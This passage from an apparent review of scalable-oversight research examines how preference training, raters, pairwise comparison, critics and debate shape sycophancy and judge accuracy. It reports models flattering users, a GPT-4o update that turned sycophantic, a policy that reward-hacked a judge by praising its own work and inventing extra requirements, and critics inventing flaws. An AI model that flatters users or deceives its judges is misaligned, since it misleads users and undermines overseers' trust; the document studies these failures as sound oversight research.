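Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, agreeing responses score 1, corrections score 0.5, and β is 0.5. Then m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 2.7, and agreement rises to about 40%. With the same scores, a model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify when the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, even if the reward is biased.

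The multipliers are exponential, so a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, and the tenth scores 3. The average score is 1 for corrections and only 0.3 for agreement. With β at 2, agreement falls from 20% to 17%, as the averages would suggest. With β at 0.5, it rises to 58%, because training gives much more weight to the rare agreeing response that scores 3. By the second theorem, average scores determine whether agreement rises or falls only when optimization is weak enough. The third theorem gives a similar result for sampling several responses and keeping the best, where the weights depend on how each response ranks.

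Two further theorems relate the reward model's scores to the raters' preferences. They concern pairs of responses in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer agreement, averaged over the pairs, are positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, the raters' bias still carries over to the reward model as long as it is large compared with the error.

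A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, so a reward model can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction. The bias towards agreement also depends on the user's view rather than the topic. Raters can reward agreement with both sides of the same dispute, so a developer can't remove the bias by balancing the dataset between the two sides.

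Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias by adding a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, a developer who looked only at the average across all prompts could miss the problem. The test used responses from a model that was told to agree or correct, and these may differ from what a policy would write by itself.

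The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that prevents the increase. The developer subtracts β × log(m₁/m₀) from the score of each response that agrees with a false claim, whenever that amount is positive. This correction, like Roger's suggestion of avoiding questions where the judge has no useful signal, requires the developer to know first which claims are false.

### Raters and users

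In consultancy, the judge reports their own belief. Someone who rates replies to their own messages does much the same, but a hired rater usually judges a conversation between a model and somebody else. If the user believes a falsehood and the rater is neutral, the rater's starting odds are 1 to 1, and in the numerical example the model gets more reward for telling the truth. Independent raters should therefore remove much of the incentive to agree with users.

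Having people other than the user rate the responses may not remove all sycophancy, because some raters will share the user's misconception. Others may reward a supportive reply on the user's behalf even though they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, because they can then reward agreement with themselves.

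The figures for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on replies to their own prompts, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it by only 3.4, although their instructions asked them to take the user's side. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models compared and the raters recruited, and both groups favoured agreement by similar margins on contested claims about the nature of AI. A proper test would show the same pairs of responses to both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers.

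The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved users rating their own conversations. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

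OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test could hardly have exposed the problem, since the training also partly rewarded users' approval. The standard evaluations looked good too, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might help if people come to regret having been flattered, but it would still measure satisfaction rather than accuracy.

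This is the strongest real-world case for the open consultancy account, because the model could agree with the beliefs of the same people who gave approval. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The behaviour was broader than anything consultancy represents. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone who is angry with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side without judging whether any claim is true.

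### Sycophancy that no judge rewarded

Several 2026 studies examine open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

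The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in some cases. On the benchmark for opinions, a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. Preference training raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, so about 83% of its final sycophancy above that neutral level was present before preference training. More than half was present even before fine-tuning, when the model scored 72.1%. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so their examples may have passed on habits that human approval first encouraged.

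Most of the preferences used to train these models didn't come from people either. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a GPT model picked the preferred responses for Tülu 3 and for about half of the OLMo 3 pairs. For most of the remaining OLMo 3 pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without having any person or model compare the two. They assumed the large model's answers would be better.

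Blank and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yet the training data contained almost no examples of users objecting to an answer. The data also rarely rewarded flattery. In pairs where exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

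The sycophancy seems to have come from the difference between the two models that wrote the responses. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. The training method makes a policy more like the source of the preferred responses and less like the source of the rejected ones. Training on only the pairs from the large and small models produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples made little difference, which suggests the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

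This matters for the comparison with consultancy because when sycophancy increases during preference training, researchers often infer that raters rewarded it. In this experiment, sycophancy more than doubled without any judge favouring agreement, so an increase alone doesn't identify the cause. The experiment used direct preference optimization and similar methods, so it doesn't show that RLHF with human raters and a reward model works the same way.

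### Weakly held answers and obedience

The studies also disagree because they measure different things. For OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and found that preference training increased sycophancy under objections by only about three points. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with short challenges, and found a rise of 20 points.

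In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues proposed a way to make such results easier to interpret. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. They used each model's probabilities to calculate the lead, in log-odds, of its own answer over the suggested one, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5, a model that starts with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model that starts with a lead of 2 keeps it, although the suggestion carried the same weight for both.

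Training after the initial text-prediction stage multiplied the models' leads by about two to twenty, while their accuracy mostly changed by a few points. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often when the question came with a suggestion, even though the suggestion influenced them no less. A benchmark that counts changed answers would show this as reduced sycophancy. The larger leads would also make it harder for a user to correct the model when it was wrong.

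Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Even before fine-tuning, all the models gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's, so preference training can't be the original cause. Some of this effect may not be deference, because a sentence that merely mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it.

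By contrast, models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers during a conversation when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and every later version gave in more often. Finished models abandoned between 6% and 52% of the answers they had held most firmly, so weakly held answers can't be the whole explanation. When the user suggested a specific alternative, OLMo-2 gave up every one of its firmest answers. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo-2 it grew with each stage.

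These models may have learned to treat an objection as an instruction. A model trained to do what users ask might well change its answer when told to, and some of the challenges used by Blank and colleagues were commands, such as "Correct yourself immediately". But Yao and colleagues saw the same behaviour after an objection that contained no command. If obedience explains the behaviour, the models must have learned to obey more than literal instructions, and none of these experiments distinguishes that from a tendency to please users. The experiments also used fairly small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and did no reasoning beforehand.

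A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Consultancy can explain why a model might have learned to use information about the user, but the increase doesn't show that it learned this from raters.

Open consultancy therefore describes one cause of sycophancy, and probably not the main one in the small open models. It is most convincing as an explanation when people reward answers to their own questions and the policy can tell what they believe, as with the GPT-4o update. It explains little of the sycophancy in a model that copies another model's habits, or in one that gave weight to users' claims before anyone rated its responses. Developers of the largest models don't release copies from each stage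 of training, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes in those models.

### When the judge defers to the model

Judges can also agree too readily with the model, which is easy to confuse with sycophancy. Recchia and colleagues studied this in their main experiment, with 106 freelancers and 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers gave a probability for each answer, then revised their estimate after reading GPT-4's answer. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers knew that it was sometimes wrong.

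After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research was of some use. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. When the answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, which probably helps explain why the questions gave no overall benefit.

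GPT-4 didn't adapt its answers to what the freelancers believed, so this wasn't sycophancy. The freelancers trusted the source, whichever answer it gave. Such trust has a different effect in training. In the odds example, suppose the judge has no view on the question but expects the model to be right 75% of the time. Any answer the model gives then starts at odds of 3 to 1. A good argument for the truth raises the judge's confidence to 90%, and the weaker argument for a falsehood raises it to 82%. The true answer still gets a higher reward, but its advantage shrinks from 15 points to 8. If the judge instead strongly believed the falsehood, the false answer would get the higher reward.

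The remedies differ too. Using raters who don't share the user's beliefs should reduce the reward for sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce deference, because a neutral rater who trusts the model will still approve too many of its wrong answers.

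## What changes when raters compare two responses

A rater who trusts the model and reads only one answer has little reason to doubt it. But most preference data come from comparisons, so the rater usually has a second response to read. If the two responses give different answers, the rater sees a case for each, which seems closer to debate than to consultancy.

Lambert calls the choice between ratings and rankings the largest decision in collecting preference data. With ratings, a person scores each response separately, for example from 1 to 5. With rankings, they put two or more responses in order, often on a scale that also records how strongly they prefer one. Some datasets contain pairs that nobody compared directly. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each response received its own score, and the highest-scoring response was then paired with a random lower-scoring one.

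### How often the two responses disagree

In debate and double consultancy, experimenters make sure the judge hears a case for each answer. Raters comparing an ordinary pair of responses have no such guarantee. The two responses usually come from the same model or closely related models, are generated independently, and often give the same answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one with probability p. Two independent samples will both be right with probability p², both be wrong with probability (1 − p)², and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

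| Chance that one response is right | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 42% | 49% |

When p is 0.9, the rater sees one right answer and one wrong one in only 18% of pairs. In most other pairs, both answers are right, so the rater's choice can depend only on how well each response presents its answer. When p is 0.3, both answers are wrong in 49% of pairs, which is more than half of the pairs that contain a wrong answer. A rater who has to choose between two wrong answers can only reward the more convincing one.

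These probabilities apply to a single question, and using a policy's average accuracy instead understates how often both responses are wrong when accuracy varies between questions. A policy that was right 75% of the time on every question would give two wrong answers in about 6% of pairs. If p is 0.9 on three quarters of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, the policy is still right 75% of the time overall, but 13% of pairs contain two wrong answers. A model that misunderstands something will usually misunderstand it in both samples. Taking the responses from two different models helps only if the models make different mistakes.

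When a question has more than two possible answers, the two responses can disagree and both be wrong. If there are four options, the policy is right with probability p = 0.3, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three options, the responses disagree in 75% of pairs. Neither response is right in 44% of those disagreements.

Raters may not notice that one response is more accurate than the other. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test with pairs of long factual answers. The researchers added one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, to one answer in each pair and tried to keep the style the same. On average, three annotators called a tie in 18% of comparisons and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. Raters might well do worse if the less accurate answer were also better written.

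### What a second case adds for the judge

Arnesen and colleagues separately measured how much a judge gains from a second case, from seeing both cases together, and from debate. They used the same stories and the same fine-tuned judge throughout. They also divided the questions by difficulty, counting a question as easier if their debate model, before preference training, picked the right answer when it could choose which side to defend.

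| Procedure | What the judge sees | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

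Single consultancy is the ordinary version in which the consultant is assigned one answer to argue for. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears the consultant argue for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. This corrects for a judge who is generally too trusting or too suspicious. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a 90% probability after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 80% after hearing the case for that one. In single consultancy, this judge accepts whichever answer the consultant argues for and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the true answer gets 90% from the first verdict and 20% from the second, so it averages 55% and the judge gets the question right.

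In double consultancy, the judge sees both cases at once, which added another three points. The second case can also include evidence that the first left out, even though its writer never saw the first. This may be a large part of the benefit, because withheld evidence was the main cause of judges' mistakes in the human consultancy studies.

Debate added only two more points, and they may not have come from rebuttal. The consultant used in all three forms of consultancy had trained without an opponent, while the debaters had trained against one. To see whether this difference mattered, the researchers also trained models that spoke only once. Neither side can reply in a one-turn debate, so it looks the same to the judge as double consultancy. Yet from halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debate model than with any version of the consultant, and the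 difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant. Training against an opponent apparently made the arguments more useful, even when neither side could reply.

The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn ones. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other or the judge wasn't benefiting from the refutations. Their sample transcript fits the first explanation, since each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a quotation and then largely repeats its own case. The debaters had only 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better. Debate's lead over double consultancy was nearly four points on the harder questions and almost nothing on the easier ones, so an opponent may matter more when the question is difficult.

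All these pairs contained one right answer and one wrong one, unlike many ordinary preference pairs. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used disagreements that arose naturally. The researchers put difficult multiple-choice questions to two models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 620 cases in which exactly one was right. They tested two much weaker models as judges, which were right about 20% of the time on their own, 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with a five-turn debate.

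Double consultancy beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, expert pair and question set. The gap was largest on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, where debate judges were right less than 45% of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that following a long exchange may hurt a weak judge more than it helps. Even double consultancy did worse than always siding with the stronger of the two models, which would have been right about 65% of the time. In a preliminary test on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that adding a second independent consultant brought no gain over a single consultant.

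The closest evidence on human judges comes from the study in which Recchia and colleagues had people question a model that was usually correct. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This group was 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, but the study found no significant benefit overall. Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model's own answer. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. However, people who defer less may also reject some of the model's right answers.

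### Whether comparison makes style matter more

Seeing two responses together can also draw a rater's attention to differences unrelated to truth. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on four open models acting as judges. They took pairs in which the judge preferred one response and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, without changing its content. When the judge compared the pair again, it switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases. When it scored each response separately, its preference changed in about 9%.

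Judges making direct comparisons also picked a winner when they should have had no preference. In a second test, both responses in each pair followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores were equal for 85% to 93% of pairs, but judges comparing the responses directly called a tie for only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Separate scoring may look stable partly because a coarse scale misses small differences, but it also stayed accurate when one response broke an instruction and sounded assertive, while direct comparison became much less accurate.

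This reluctance to call ties matters because in many preference pairs, 82% of them when p is 0.9, both responses give the same answer. A judge who picks a winner in nearly all of these pairs will mostly record preferences about style, and the reward model will learn from those preferences along with any about the truth.

Comparison has advantages too. In *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o matched human verdicts on ordinary pairs 69% of the time when it compared the responses and 52% when it scored them separately. Separate scoring did better when one response looked good but failed to follow the instructions. On those pairs, GPT-3.5 was right 36% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring separately. For GPT-4o the difference was only two points (86% and 88%), so comparison may mislead stronger judges less.

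Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described what was wrong with the worse response but preferred it anyway. Weaker models judged much more accurately when they analysed each response separately before comparing the two, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 54%. A developer could ask human raters to work in the same order, though the study doesn't show whether this would help them.

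Later results also favour comparison in some settings. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small models were close to guessing when they scored pieces of reasoning one at a time, but much steadier when they compared two. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) found that the best judge of AI-generated videos, when comparing them directly, agreed with people on 74% of pairs, excluding ties. No judge that scored the videos separately did as well, though separate scores gave a better calibrated measure of each video's quality. The findings are compatible because comparison helps a judge who has no steady standard for scoring but does harm when one response is appealing for an irrelevant reason.

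Nearly all of this evidence comes from models acting as judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that comparing responses makes both people and models more biased towards wordiness and tone, while scoring them separately is easier to defeat with text designed to fool the judge. However, the research on people it cites dates from 1976. Jeong and colleagues also rely on psychological studies from the 1970s, in which people who compared options directly often focused on superficial features. Raters of AI responses may behave the same way, but a direct test would have the same people judge the same responses separately and in pairs.

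### What reaches the policy

In standard RLHF, a comparison between opposing answers affects the policy only through the reward model, which scores each new response by itself. If raters often preferred a true answer to a certain kind of false one, the reward model can learn to give that kind a low score. If they saw only pairs of wrong answers, the reward model learns which features made one more convincing than the other.

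*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes the single score as an implicit comparison with the responses in the reward model's training data. The score therefore depends on which policy wrote those responses. Some reinforcement learning algorithms add a second comparison by sampling several responses to a prompt and rewarding each according to how far its score is above the group's average. This most resembles ensembled consultancy, because a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount gives none of them an advantage. The reward model still scores each response separately.

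In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The policy generates one response and an opponent generates the other. In the main version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the model that training started from. The reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the policy's response.

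The aim is to find a policy that wins at least half the time against any alternative. If both sides use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The policy now has an opponent during training, but neither responds to the other. The contest is closer to a one-turn debate, except that nobody assigns them opposing answers.

A two-answer question shows what this changes. Let c be the probability that the preference model chooses the true answer over the false one, and suppose that two responses with the same answer are equally likely to win. If the policy tells the truth with probability q and its opponent with probability q′, then:

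policy's win rate = ½ + (q − q′)(c − ½)

If c is 0.6, a policy that tells the truth 70% of the time wins 52% of contests against an opponent that tells the truth 50% of the time. Whatever the opponent does, the policy wins more often by telling the truth more when c is above ½ and less when c is below ½. This is Roger's condition with c > ½ in place of T > F. A reward model that accurately fitted the same comparisons would also score the true answer higher exactly when c is above ½, so for a question like this, self-play pushes the policy in the same direction as ordinary RLHF.

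The two methods can differ when preferences run in a circle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people disagree, and most people prefer response 2 to response 1, response 3 to response 2, and response 1 to response 3. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model slightly favours one response, and a policy trained to maximise reward gives only that one. The Nash solution gives each response about a third of the time. That is reasonable for differences in taste, but if the three responses gave different answers to a factual question, the policy would be wrong about two thirds of the time or more. The method was designed to represent people's preferences more fully. Its experiments used text summaries, with another language model choosing the winner, and don't show whether the method makes a policy more truthful.

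*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also uses a model's comparisons as the training reward for tasks whose results no program can check. On hard prompts, the trained policies won more often when the judge made more judgments per prompt. On other prompts, the gains mostly levelled off with pairwise comparison. But a win rate measures what a judge prefers, and a policy can raise it by deceiving the judge.

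This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and each response's reward was the share of the others it beat. The judge was a small model trained to imitate the verdicts of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers also used to evaluate the finished policy. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, training led to severe reward hacking.

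When the judge did reason first, it agreed with the larger model on 94.8% of test pairs, and the larger model rated the resulting policy highly. But the policy had learned to praise its own work and to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its response met. A different judge, GPT-4.1, tended to accept these requirements as genuine, which biased it against the competing response. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, the policy scored 90.8%, while OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, scored 92.4%.

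Liu and colleagues found that policies also deceived a judge who scored responses one at a time, so comparison didn't cause the deception. But comparison didn't prevent it either, and it let policies win by making the other response look worse. In a debate, the opponent could have pointed out what the user never asked for. Training with comparisons also took roughly six times as long as training with separate scores, because the judge had to compare every response with every other one.

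### When comparison works like debate

Comparing responses puts debate-like pressure on a policy if its samples include both a true and a false answer and the judge can usually tell which is better supported. A false answer may then lose to a true one, even if a judge would have accepted it on its own. Self-play can apply this pressure throughout training, whereas a standard reward model has to generalize from pairs that raters compared earlier.

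The pressure disappears as the policy becomes consistently wrong. If it answers a question correctly only 5% of the time, 90% of pairs contain two wrong answers and fewer than 10% contain a right answer and a wrong one. A debate would still require someone to defend the alternative, however rarely the policy gives it.

A developer could copy this feature by asking the model for the best case for each of two leading answers and having raters compare those cases. This method, double consultancy, closed seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. The developer would have to know which answers are worth defending, and the method helps only if one of them is right. Ordinary preference pairs don't require choosing answers in advance, but a second sample from the same model is a poor substitute for an opponent defending a different answer.

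## What changes when raters see a critique

A developer who wants the rater to see objections can also add a critic, a model that reads the policy's answer and reports flaws or agreement. The rater then reads both the answer and the critique and decides whether the answer is right.

A critic can agree with a correct answer, whereas the second expert in a debate has to defend a rival answer even when the first is correct. When a critic objects, it only has to show that something is wrong. It doesn't have to write a working program to point out that another one crashes on an empty list. A critic can therefore help with questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong, where two samples being compared are usually both wrong.

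### What different rewards teach a critic

Let d be the share of wrong answers to which the critic objects, and a the share of right answers to which it objects. A judge who always follows the critic accepts a true answer with probability T = 1 − a and a false one with probability F = 1 − d, so:

T − F = d − a

Training on this judge's approval favours correct answers if the critic objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. A critic that objects to everything catches every error, but the judge then rejects every answer, so the policy learns nothing.

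Rewarding the critic for accurate verdicts raises d and lowers a. But the developer needs to know which answers are right, and the reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to mark mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward based on how close its mark came to an expert's. The critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark and inventing a flaw. They therefore had experts grade the critiques, trained a checker on those grades, and multiplied the critic's reward by the checker's score. The average score for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate. But the checker that gave those scores had also supplied part of the reward, so the rise is weaker evidence than new expert grades would be.

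A critic rewarded for the flaws it reports will report more of them. This raises *d*, but it also raises *a* unless someone checks the reports.

Rewarding the critic for persuading the judge doesn't require an answer key. In a 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues set the critic's reward to the share of the judge's votes that rejected the policy's solution. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, even though it lost reward whenever doing so won the policy a vote. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

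The critic can also be rewarded for recognizing expert work. In *Escaping the Verifier*, a 2025 paper on learning to reason from demonstrations, the critic sees an expert's answer beside the policy's and is rewarded for identifying the expert's. The policy is rewarded when the critic chooses wrongly. This teaches the policy to write answers that resemble an expert's, but the resemblance may be superficial if the critic can't tell a sound argument from one that only looks expert.

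### Critiques written for human raters

OpenAI researchers tested critiques on people in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), before most of the consultancy experiments took place. They fine-tuned models to imitate human criticism of summaries, then asked people to list the flaws in summaries of particular aspects of a text. Half the time, people also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could copy or edit.

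With the critiques, people reported about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Part of that change could have come from people accepting bad criticism, so Saunders and colleagues had some writers plant a flaw in a summary and record it. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them, still less than half. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without it, so the critiques didn't make people noticeably less discerning. People had the source text in front of them, which makes the task easier than a QuALITY judge's.

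In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a model to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as a reviewer would. They then compared critiques of the altered program. Because they had written the bug themselves, they knew whether a critique had missed it. Training on their ratings produced CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class critic.

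CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool that rated ChatGPT's responses, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes per program. On programs where ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of cases.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training responses that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the response's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the responses called flawless. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only responses the critic had flagged. Still, they suggest that raters working without critiques had missed many convincing errors.

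CriticGPT also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial problems than people did. People who edited its critiques removed some of these, leaving fewer than CriticGPT produced alone but more than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones, so d and a rose together. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance with a search procedure that gave extra credit for each additional comment, but they didn't know which balance was best for training a policy.

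People rated the critic's output, so the critic could have learned to write objections that sound right to them. The inserted bugs limit this risk because they give raters something definite to look for. Critics trained without these bugs did much worse in automated tests.

### A critic added to open consultancy

Neither OpenAI study compared critiques with consultancy, but Elasky and colleagues did in May 2026. They compared open consultancy, their baseline, with what they call proposer–critic debate. In the debate, a second copy of the expert read the first copy's solution, decided whether it agreed and explained why, and the two copies then exchanged speeches. In both conditions a weaker model judged whether the solution was right, and the solution was the same wherever possible.

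The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge saw the full problem and answer, so its disadvantage was in skill rather than information. This gap was often large. On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% alone and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 29%.

Most of the solutions were right, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by approving everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which takes the two verdicts separately. For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of answers the judge called wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge caught. The F1 score combines them:

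F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". If 75% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an F1 of about 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.43.

The table shows the gain from adding the critic. The false positive rates are calculated from the published counts, assuming the same share of solutions was wrong in both conditions.

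| Expert and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | False positive rate in consultancy | False positive rate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 42% | 42% |
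| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 38% | 43% |

In the first three pairings, the share of all solutions that were wrong but accepted by the judge fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The judges rejected right solutions about as often as before, so F fell while T barely moved. This helps a developer more than rejecting fewer right solutions would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only wastes some good work.

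But part of that fall came from the critic undoing the effect of the consultant's arguments. The critic's opening message still made the Qwen and Gemini judges accept fewer wrong solutions than when they judged the answer alone, which is closer to how a reward model works. Opus 4.5 had rejected too many right solutions when judging alone, and the critic mainly made it more lenient, raising its acceptance of right solutions by 33 points and of wrong ones by about 9.

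The larger Qwen result also depends on the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the consultant's defence and work through an example independently. These instructions made the judge perform worse in consultancy, where it sometimes reported a bug in a correct program. Removing them raised macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but hardly changed it with the critic, so the gain from the critic shrank to 7.3 points. The researchers treat this as the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the logic tasks with a simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points haven't been checked in the same way.

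### Extra arguments and a second consultant

Adding rebuttals made little difference to the judges in the three successful pairings. Verdicts after the critic's first message matched those after the full exchange on 94% to 99% of questions, and macro-F1 was statistically the same. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, suggests that one answer, one independent critique and one judgment may be enough for labelling. It adds that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which the experiments didn't test.

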